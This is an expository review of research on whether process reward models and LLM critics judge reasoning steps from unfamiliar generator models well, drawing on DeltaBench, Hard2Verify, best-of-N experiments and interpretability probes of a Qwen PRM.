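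None of ProcessBench's 2024 generators is a reasoning model, a model trained to work through a problem at length and revise its work before answering. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 solutions from such models, including QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The set covers mathematics (562 solutions), programming (373), the natural sciences (154) and general reasoning (147).

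The solutions average 4,418 tokens. GPT-4 grouped each solution's steps into sections, 16 on average, and annotators with master's or doctoral degrees marked the flawed sections. He et al. calculated an F1 on the flawed sections of each solution and averaged the scores across solutions. This F1 counts every flawed section, not only the first, so it is not comparable with ProcessBench F1.

The DeltaBench evaluation flagged every section that scored more than one standard deviation below the PRM's average score on the benchmark. It did not reuse thresholds from ProcessBench because the two sets of solutions are so different. It also included a test that needs no threshold, which measured how often a PRM's lowest-scored section is flawed.

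| Verifier | F1, all subjects | F1, mathematics | Lowest-scored section is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.2 | 29.6 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 26.4 | 24.2 | 41.1% |
| RLHFlow's PRM on DeepSeek data | 12.0 | 12.3 | 12.6% |
| RLHFlow's PRM on Mistral data | 9.5 | 9.4 | 9.0% |
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 3.1 | 1.3 | 31.9% |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 2.2 | 0.8 | 31.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo, as critic | 40.8 | 37.6 | – |
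| DeepSeek-R1, as critic | 28.4 | 24.2 | – |
| o1-mini, as critic | 19.9 | 16.7 | – |

The Skywork PRMs have by far the lowest F1 scores, but they pick out a flawed section much more often than the RLHFlow PRMs do. Their ranking of sections carried over better than you would expect from their F1 scores, so the threshold rule was probably a poor fit for them. A PRM can therefore seem to fail on a new generator's solutions because its scores have shifted up or down, even though it still ranks flawed steps below sound ones.

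He and colleagues report these scores by subject, not by source model, but they do compare the source models' mistakes. Calculation errors make up 17.9% of QwQ's errors but only 3.1% of DeepSeek-R1's, whose most common failing is faulty reasoning. Most verifiers detect calculation errors best and strategy errors worst. DeepSeek-V3's F1, for example, is 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. If two source models differed only in that one had a 15-point higher share of calculation errors and a correspondingly lower share of strategy errors, DeepSeek-V3's score would differ between them by roughly 2 points, so the mix of error types alone would produce only a small gap.

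The three source models also critiqued their own solutions and each other's. All three did worse on their own, and DeepSeek-R1's F1 was 36% lower on its own solutions than on the others'. They may miss the kinds of mistakes they tend to make.

### Proofs by frontier models

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, solved by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Removing unsuitable responses left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Mathematicians marked every step, which took about 90 minutes per solution before review, and rejected any step that lacked justification or relied on an earlier error. The published percentages correspond to 42 sound solutions and 158 flawed ones.

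In one of the tasks, as in ProcessBench, the verifier must locate the first error. The next table compares results on this task with those on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench. Each cell gives F1, then error accuracy and correct accuracy. The critic scores come from single deterministic answers, without majority voting.

| Verifier | Omni-MATH | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 71.1 (64.8, 78.8) | 37.3 (28.1, 55.6) |
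| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.3 (55.2, 83.0) | 32.5 (25.6, 44.4) |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 21.0 (14.0, 41.9) | 8.4 (5.5, 17.6) |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 19.2 (13.6, 32.8) | 7.5 (5.5, 11.8) |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as critic | 48.8 (33.7, 88.4) | 16.4 (10.1, 42.9) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as critic | 41.3 (27.1, 86.3) | 2.5 (1.3, 97.6) |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, as critic | 39.4 (27.0, 72.6) | 18.9 (10.8, 76.2) |
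| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as critic | 32.6 (26.1, 43.6) | 16.0 (9.5, 50.0) |

Every verifier lost more than half of its error accuracy. The PRMs kept 39% to 46% of it, and the critics kept 5% to 40%. The critics have no training generator, so a mismatch between training and test solutions cannot explain their drop. Since they lost about as much as the PRMs or more, such a mismatch is not needed to explain the PRMs' drop.

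The PRM figures have wide margins of error. They imply that the Qwen PRMs were tested on only 18 sound and 82 flawed solutions, perhaps because Pandit and colleagues set the others aside for choosing thresholds. The larger PRM's correct accuracy of 55.6% has a margin of about 23 points either way, so its apparent fall from 78.8% may be partly chance. Its error accuracy fell by far more than its margin of about 10 points.

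The larger PRM flagged at least one step in 78% of the flawed solutions but located the first error in only 28%. It also flagged at least one step in 44% of the sound solutions. Llama-3.3-70B had the opposite problem. It accepted 41 of the 42 sound solutions but located only 2 of the 158 errors. Stronger critics did much better. GPT-5 reached an F1 of 69.7, and the open model gpt-oss-120B reached 60.6.

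Pandit and colleagues break accuracy down by source model only for three critics, which are the same models that wrote the solutions. They measured how often each critic accepted correct steps and rejected incorrect ones:

| Critic | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected | Whose errors it caught least often |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | Gemini 2.5 Pro's |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | Its own |
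| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | Those of the two stronger models |

All three critics caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, which was also the weakest of the three solvers. Only four of its 72 solutions were sound, compared with 38 of the 128 by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A critic's accuracy on Claude Sonnet 4's sound solutions would rest on just those four cases, so the step-level rates are more informative.

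Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It was therefore more likely to accept steps in its own solutions, whether they were correct or not. Poor self-checking cannot fully explain why it missed its own errors, however, because GPT-5 also had the most trouble detecting Gemini's errors.

Newer studies have not filled the gap for PRMs. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning, groups its solutions by the model that wrote them, but the groups are small. Llama-3.2-3B wrote 25 of the biology solutions, and accuracy measured on 25 cases can be off by 20 points. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares newer critics on whole proofs. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the acceptance rate for sound proofs and the rejection rate for flawed ones, ranged from 76.6% for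 Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller open models accepted flawed proofs more often, as the weaker critics did on Hard2Verify.

### Stronger models' errors are harder to find

The frontier-model results confound the strength of a generator with the difficulty of its problems. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated the two in an experiment with 15 models, from Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o. Each model both generated and verified solutions. The problems included 2,347 in mathematics, and each generator attempted every problem 64 times.

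A verifier read a solution, wrote out its reasoning and judged the whole solution correct or incorrect. Zhou and colleagues compared its verdict with a check of the final answer. To compare generators fairly, they measured how often the verifier rejected wrong solutions only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once.

Verifiers rejected fewer wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the rejection rate on mathematics fell from 68% for Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions to 17% for Qwen3-32B's. Acceptance of correct solutions rose slightly. The same pattern appeared in knowledge questions and verbal reasoning for nearly all the verifiers.

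Zhou and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make other surface errors, while a strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution looks sound. Zhou and colleagues also had another language model search the solutions for surface errors, and it found fewer in those written by stronger models.

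Grading mistakes could exaggerate the effect. A strong model seldom gets an easy problem wrong, so a larger share of the answers that the checking program marks wrong may be correct. When a verifier rightly accepts one of these answers, the experiment counts a miss. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to catch some of these cases.

The study did not include PRMs. A PRM scores each step, so it may flag the overlooked case at the step where it matters, or the consistent reasoning that follows may mislead it just as easily. The Hard2Verify results fit the second possibility, but they also involve harder problems and a stricter standard of proof.

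### Difficulty, length and family

Zhou and colleagues also found that problem difficulty has a different effect from generator strength. As problems got harder, verifiers' rejection of wrong solutions showed no clear trend, but they accepted fewer correct ones. This was partly because they often solved the problem themselves, got it wrong, and then rejected a correct solution that disagreed with theirs. On hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections contained such a mistake.

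On ProcessBench, the error accuracy of the PRM trained on PRM800K falls much more than its correct accuracy from GSM8K to Omni-MATH. One likely reason is that it has to find the exact step with the error, which is harder in a longer solution. Another is that the olympiad sets contain no solutions from the weaker generators, the two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models and the two Llama 3 models. These four wrote 96 of the 207 flawed solutions on GSM8K and 215 of the 594 on MATH. Some of the fall that researchers attribute to harder problems may therefore come from stronger generators. Comparing weak and strong generators within MATH would help show how much.

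Length is a weaker explanation for the drop on Hard2Verify. Its solutions average 9.3 steps, compared with 8.6 for the flawed solutions on Omni-MATH, although each step may contain more reasoning. On DeltaBench, the critics' scores fell markedly as solutions grew from about 3,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 7,000, but the PRMs' scores stayed fairly stable. He and colleagues attribute this to PRMs working through a solution one section at a time. The PRMs scored low at every length, so whatever makes these solutions hard for them affects the shorter ones too.

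Memorised problems could also inflate the ProcessBench scores and make the drop look larger. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a paper on combining several models as verifiers, points out that ProcessBench's problems have been public for years and that a verifier may have seen them and their solutions in training. This is less likely for Hard2Verify, which uses problems from more recent competitions.

RLHFlow's two PRMs share a backbone but were trained on solutions from different models, so comparing them is a small test of whether a PRM judges solutions better when they come from a model family it was trained on. On ProcessBench, which has no DeepSeek solutions, the Mistral-trained PRM is ahead by 1.8 points. On DeltaBench, which includes solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the DeepSeek-trained PRM is ahead by 2.6 points. Taken alone, these results suggest that a shared family helps.

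A third benchmark makes that interpretation doubtful. *Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B to write correct solutions and GPT-4o to insert errors, which gave 2,995 test cases. The DeepSeek-trained PRM scores 2.7 points higher on this benchmark, though no DeepSeek model wrote any of the solutions. Gaps of this size between the two PRMs apparently arise for reasons unrelated to model family.

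A PRM may even be at a disadvantage when it shares a family with the generator, since the critics on DeltaBench were worst at judging their own solutions. Zhou and colleagues mention a concurrent study that found verification across model families particularly effective. If the same holds for PRMs, one with a Qwen backbone could miss mistakes that Qwen generators typically make, though training on Qwen solutions could make it better at judging such solutions. Breaking down ProcessBench results by family would show only the net result of these two effects.

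## What happens when a PRM selects or guides another model's answers

Several groups have tested whether a PRM transfers between models by keeping the PRM fixed, changing the model whose answers it selects or steers, and measuring how many problems that model then gets right. This is close to how developers use PRMs, but it only indirectly tests whether a PRM can judge another model's steps, because the gain in accuracy also depends on the model generating the answers.

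### How much a PRM can add

Suppose a generator solves a problem with probability p, and a PRM chooses between two of its answers. When one answer is right and the other wrong, the PRM picks the right one with probability q. The two answers differ in this way with probability 2p(1 − p), so the PRM raises accuracy on the problem by

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)q - p = p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

A PRM with q = 0.8 adds 15 points if the generator is right half the time, but only 5.4 points if the generator is right 90% of the time. It adds nothing on problems that the generator always or never solves, so even a perfect PRM would not help a model that always solves half of a test set and never solves the other half.

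Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is right. A generator that solves a problem once in 20 attempts produces at least one right answer 34% of the time with 8 samples and 96% of the time with 64. With 64 samples, though, the PRM usually has to find a few right answers among about 60 wrong ones.

Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer from several samples, also improves accuracy and needs no PRM. A PRM's gain over a single answer therefore overstates its contribution, and its gain over a majority vote on the same samples is a better measure.

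### Best-of-N with a new generator

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that built Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, compared generators that had produced a PRM's training data with generators that had not in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*. They made two training sets from GSM8K and MATH problems. For the first, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics wrote 15 solutions to each problem and continued each partial solution 16 times. For the second, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct wrote both the solutions and the continuations. Each set has about 1.5 million step labels, and the researchers trained a PRM with a Llama-3.1-8B backbone on each.

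Their labels fall between the hard and soft kinds. If a share s of the continuations reach the known answer, the label is

$$r = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(1 - s + s\,e^{\eta}\right)$$

The constant η sets how optimistic the label is. The formula gives nearly the soft label when η is close to zero and approaches the hard label as η grows. If 4 of 16 continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1, while this formula gives 0.48 at η = 2 and 0.86 at η = 10. The researchers used η = 2 for the Mistral data and η = 10 for the DeepSeek data.

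The table shows accuracy with a single answer, then with the answer the PRM scored highest out of 64. A solution's score is the score of its lowest-scoring step. MATH500 is a set of 500 test problems from MATH.

| Who wrote and continued the training solutions | Test generator | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | Same model | 78.1 → 89.5 (+11.4) | 29.4 → 41.3 (+11.9) |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 88.2 → 90.7 (+2.5) | 51.0 → 57.0 (+6.0) |
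| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | Same model | 82.0 → 90.0 (+8.0) | 42.8 → 53.5 (+10.7) |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | – | 66.2 → 70.4 (+4.2) |

On MATH500, changing the generator roughly halved the gain. But both new generators were much stronger than the ones they replaced, so there were fewer wrong answers to correct. The PRMs removed 17% and 19% of the errors with familiar generators, and 12% with each of the new ones. That drop could come from the change of generator or from the remaining problems being harder. A PRM trained on the new generator's own solutions would help separate these causes, but the researchers did not train one.

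Zhang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the labels caused the smaller gains, because the PRM learned to score each step by whether Mistral, a weaker model, could finish the solution from there. The PRM's unfamiliarity with the solutions could also explain the smaller gains, since in each training set the same model generated the solutions and completed them from each step.

With the Llama-based generator, accuracy stopped rising after 8 samples. PRMs trained on ordinary hard labels did worse with 64 samples (68.8%) than with 16 (69.7%). The researchers call this reward hacking, because a larger sample is more likely to include a wrong solution that the PRM scores highly. The same thing happened when a PRM with a smaller backbone, Llama-3.2-1B, scored solutions from the Mistral model it was trained on. Accuracy peaked at 37.0% with 16 samples and fell to 36.3% with 64. A plateau is therefore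 not a clear sign that a PRM transfers poorly to a new generator.

*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* describes a similar failure in step-by-step search. As the computing budget grows, the search reaches partial solutions unlike the PRM's training data, and the PRM wrongly gives some of them high scores. The paper proposes using a second model to predict when the PRM is unreliable.

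The PRMs transferred to a new generator better than outcome reward models did. When choosing among 64 solutions from DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, an outcome reward model trained on the Mistral data picked the right answer for 88.1% of GSM8K problems, no better than taking a single answer. On MATH500 it improved accuracy by 2.4 points, while the PRM improved it by 6.0. The PRM's lead on MATH500 was 3.6 points, up from 2.0 with the original Mistral generator. Scoring individual steps may make a reward model less dependent on how a particular generator's complete solutions look, though with only 500 problems the larger lead could be chance.

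### Three generators, one set of PRMs

Jia and colleagues trained six PRMs on *Math-Shepherd* solutions with a Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct backbone. Each PRM then chose among answers to the MATH500 problems from three generators that differ greatly in ability. The table gives results for their weakest-link method, which learns from final answers, and for the PRM trained on plain Monte Carlo labels.

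| Test generator | Single answer | Majority vote, N = 64 | Monte Carlo PRM, N = 64 | Weakest link, N = 8 | Weakest link, N = 32 | Weakest link, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Under 10 | 22.8 | 33.2 | 25.0 | 31.2 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.6 | 63.2 | 65.4 | 59.4 | 66.0 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.8 | 70.6 | 69.6 | 69.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

With 64 samples, the weakest-link PRM added more than 25 points for Mistral, 23.2 for Llama and 5.6 for Qwen. It beat majority voting by 12.6, 4.6 and 0.8 points, respectively. The gain shrank as the generator improved, and the Qwen backbone gave no visible advantage on Qwen's answers. Majority voting is easier to beat when the generator is usually wrong, because the right answer is then seldom the most common one.

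The gap between the two PRMs was similar for all three generators, at 2.2, 2.4 and 1.8 points. Both PRMs learned from the same solutions, so the difference comes from the labels and training method. The gap did not widen from Mistral to Qwen, as we would expect if Monte Carlo labels from an old, weak completer were especially harmful for strong generators. However, an accuracy measured on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, so a small effect is still possible.

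With 64 samples, two of the other PRMs, ImplicitPRM and OmegaPRM, did worse than majority voting for all three generators. ImplicitPRM got worse on Mistral's answers as the number of samples rose, from 19.0% with 8 to 17.6% with 64. Yet it was the best of the six on Qwen's answers with 8 samples. A ranking of PRMs on one generator's answers may therefore not hold for another's.

### Guiding a team of agents

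Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025), in *MASPRM*, moved a PRM from Qwen to Llama in a different setting, where several copies of a small model, each with its own role, pass messages to one another until one gives the final answer. The PRM scores the conversation after each message, and a search procedure uses the scores to decide which messages to follow up.

To make training data, the researchers ran a tree search over conversations between Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct agents:

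1. At each turn, the acting agent proposes several possible messages.
2. The search follows them to the end and gives a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.
3. The value of a message is the average reward of the searches that passed through it.
4. The PRM learns to give the higher score to whichever of two alternative messages has the higher value.

The scores are therefore value estimates for a team of small Qwen models, and they could mislead a search when a different model writes the messages. Yazdani and colleagues tested this by replacing the agents with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct while keeping the same PRM, which had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen backbone. The search ran 10 simulations per problem and considered up to three messages at each point.

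With the Llama agents, the PRM was 8.7 to 13.0 points more accurate than policy likelihood, which ranks messages by the probability the agents themselves assign to them. The test sets were GSM8K, MATH, MMLU (general knowledge) and LogiQA (logical reading comprehension). With the original Qwen agents, the gains were 20.4 points on GSM8K, 9.3 on MATH, 14.7 on MMLU and 9.0 on LogiQA, so the swap to Llama reduced the largest gain but hardly changed the smallest.

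The PRM also beat an outcome reward model of the same size, by 4.0 to 8.0 points with the Llama agents and by 4.1 to 14.5 points with the Qwen agents. This is good evidence that value estimates made for one model can guide a model from a different family, at least when both are small.

Part of the gain over policy likelihood comes from using a larger model to judge smaller ones. On GSM8K, with the original agents, a PRM with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone added 7.3 points and one with a 7-billion-parameter backbone added 20.4. The researchers did not train a PRM on Llama conversations, so the results do not show how much accuracy was lost by switching to Llama agents. They did measure the loss from changing the problems. A PRM trained on MATH reached 73.6% on GSM8K, compared with 82.9% for one trained on GSM8K, and the average loss across four such changes was 5.8 points.

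### Reasoning models

The new generators discussed so far all write fairly conventional solutions. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to seven generators, three of which are reasoning models. At each step, the generator wrote five possible continuations, each ending at a double line break, the PRM scored them, and the generator carried on from the highest-scoring one.

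The table shows accuracy for a single ordinary attempt, then with the PRM's guidance.

| Generator | Type | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Standard | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| Mathstral-7B | Standard | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | Standard | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Standard | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
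| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Reasoning | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |

The PRM raised the accuracy of every standard model on every test set. Qwen models generated its training solutions, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained the least, 3.4 points on average, while the three standard models from other families gained between 5.5 and 9.4 points. These results don't support the idea that the PRM's training solutions and the generator need to come from the same family. They also don't show that a shared family is a handicap, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with the highest accuracy of the four.

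For the reasoning models, accuracy fell in eight of nine cases. Dontsov and colleagues conclude that PRMs "consistently fail" to improve such models, but on OlympiadBench the PRM raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 24% to 41.5%, the biggest gain in the table. This is also the only case where guided accuracy exceeded the model's chance of getting at least one of four ordinary attempts right, which was 32%. The researchers do not discuss this result, which could be a real effect or a mistake in the table.

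Most of the drops are small. A score of 74% on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, so the drops of 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.0 for gpt-oss-20B on MATH500 could easily be due to chance. The results are stronger evidence that the PRM failed to help these two models than that it harmed them.

This may be partly because Qwen3-8B had little room to improve. It solved 74% of the MATH500 problems in one attempt, and four attempts included a right answer for only 75%. That does not explain DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's fall on the same problems, because four attempts would have raised its chance of a right answer from 54% to 65%.

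Dontsov and colleagues think the PRM had not seen this style of writing in training. They point out that the PRM helped DeepSeekMath-7B, which also went through reinforcement learning but does not write a long stretch of thinking before its answer. That makes the thinking text a more likely cause than reinforcement learning, although the comparison rests on one model.

Their examples show how different the text is. Asked to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which equals −50, NuminaMath-7B wrote a tidy list of numbered steps but added a stray 100 at the end and answered 50. Qwen3-8B paired off the terms, reached −50 early and then kept checking it with shorter sums, interrupting itself with "Wait" and "Hmm". A PRM trained on tidy solutions has seen few passages like Qwen3-8B's, and it could give a useful check a low score because the check doesn't advance the solution.

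Choosing a continuation at every double line break may make matters worse. A reasoning model can recover from a bad step, so a step's correctness matters less to its final answer than it does for a model that never revises earlier steps. If the PRM favours continuations that look clean, it may steer the model away from the doubts and revisions that lead to a correction. Dontsov and colleagues did not try another way of dividing the text or retrain the PRM on reasoning models' solutions, so neither explanation has been tested.

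### Formatting and mathematics inside a PRM

Dontsov and colleagues also looked inside the PRM for the cause. They first trained linear probes, simple models that predict the PRM's score from the values computed by one of its 28 layers. For each generator, they fit the probes on 10,000 reasoning steps and tested them on another 2,000. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in scores that a probe predicts.

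For the standard models' solutions, R² was near zero in the early layers and peaked in the second half of the network. For the reasoning models' solutions, it was already above 0.6 at the second layer. Early layers mostly carry information about individual words and symbols, so the researchers infer that the PRM scores reasoning text by its surface features.

The probes show that the PRM handles the two kinds of text differently, but not that its scores for reasoning text are wrong. If a reasoning model mixes short remarks with real calculations, a probe could predict much of the variation from the kind of step alone, even if the PRM judged the calculations well.

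The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, which break the numbers in a layer into many features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often interpret one by reading the text that activates it. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, with 60 active at once, and was trained on 800 million tokens generated by Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1.

To find features linked to reasoning models, they compared each feature's average activation per token on the two kinds of text:

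$$\text{Score}_f = \frac{\bar{a}_f^{\text{reasoning}}}{\bar{a}_f^{\text{reasoning}} + \bar{a}_f^{\text{standard}} + \epsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A feature that is equally active on both kinds of text scores 0.5, and one that scores above 0.7 is at least 2.3 times as active on reasoning text as on the other kind. At layer 15, the researchers looked for features that scored above 0.7 in at least 80% of 72 comparisons between a reasoning model and a standard one, then checked those features on 36 other comparisons.

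They found 50 such features. Ten responded to mathematics, including one for equations and one for words such as "remainder" and "slope". The other 40 responded to things like spacing, unusual characters, brackets and ellipses. The researchers conclude that the PRM mainly recognises the style of reasoning models and does not evaluate their mathematics.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The 80% is a share of 50 features chosen because they distinguish the two kinds of text, not of everything the PRM uses. Reasoning models and standard models solve the same kinds of problem, so one would expect the differences to be in formatting. The analysis also doesn't show that the 40 features affect the PRM's scores. The researchers could test this by switching the features off and checking whether the scores or the final answers improve.

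Other evidence also suggests that PRMs respond to more than correctness. Chen, Wang and colleagues report in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* that PRMs tend to choose responses with similar underlying patterns. The PRMs may prefer a familiar style, but right answers to a problem may also resemble one another more than wrong ones do. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) attributes PRM bias to imbalanced and noisy step labels, which can teach a PRM to reward fluent text and steps that look plausible on their own. If so, better labels would help even when the generator's style is unfamiliar.

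### Why better answers do not show better step judgements

The clearest evidence that selecting answers and finding errors are different skills comes from four PRMs that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained on one Qwen backbone. Their ProcessBench F1 ranged from 28.9 to 56.5, but their best-of-8 accuracy ranged only from 64.3% to 65.9%, and the two measures ranked the PRMs differently. Majority voting beat all four, at 66.2%. Song and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.05 between PRMBench scores and best-of-8 accuracy, which means the two rankings were essentially unrelated.

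Jia and colleagues' six PRMs share a backbone and training solutions, so their results allow another check. The next table shows each PRM's average ProcessBench F1 beside its best-of-N accuracy, which is averaged over the three generators and three sample sizes.

| PRM | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| PQM | 38.1 | 52.0 |
| ImplicitPRM | 32.5 | 49.6 |
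| OmegaPRM | 30.8 | 46.1 |
| SCAN | 29.1 | 54.2 |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 27.8 | 53.8 |

The weakest-link PRM is best at both locating errors and choosing answers, but the two PRMs that are worst at locating errors rank second and third at choosing answers. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.14. It is 0.09 when F1 is computed only on the MATH part of ProcessBench, the part closest to the best-of-N problems, so different problem sets don't fully explain the mismatch.

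Best-of-N and ProcessBench results differ partly because best-of-N gives a PRM full credit for choosing a right answer reached through a flawed step, while ProcessBench counts accepting that solution as a mistake. Best-of-N scoring therefore favours PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels.

A PRM can also select good answers without locating errors correctly. If a solution goes wrong at step 3 and the PRM gives its lowest score to step 6, ProcessBench records a miss, but the solution still gets a low overall score and loses to a better one. An outcome reward model doesn't score individual steps, yet the one that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained chose the right answer for 89.5% of GSM8K problems, given 64 samples per problem from DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. Their PRM trained on hard labels managed 89.3%.

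A PRM with a high F1 can also select answers poorly, because best-of-N depends on the PRM's worst mistakes. Suppose a PRM gives 2% of wrong solutions a higher score than any right solution gets. That would hardly affect its F1. But if half of a generator's solutions are wrong, about 8% of samples of 8 and 47% of samples of 64 would contain at least one of these overrated solutions, and the PRM would pick a wrong answer.

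For transfer between models, the most important difference between best-of-N and step-level benchmarks is that best-of-N compares solutions by the same generator to the same problem. A PRM might score every step by a Llama model 0.3 lower than an equally good step by a Qwen model because the Llama model's layout is unfamiliar. If each solution's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, all the Llama solutions drop by 0.3 and the PRM still picks the same one. ProcessBench applies one threshold to all solutions, so many sound Llama steps would fall below it and the PRM would wrongly mark them as errors. A best-of-N test that switched from the Qwen generator to the Llama one and measured final answers would show no loss from this bias.
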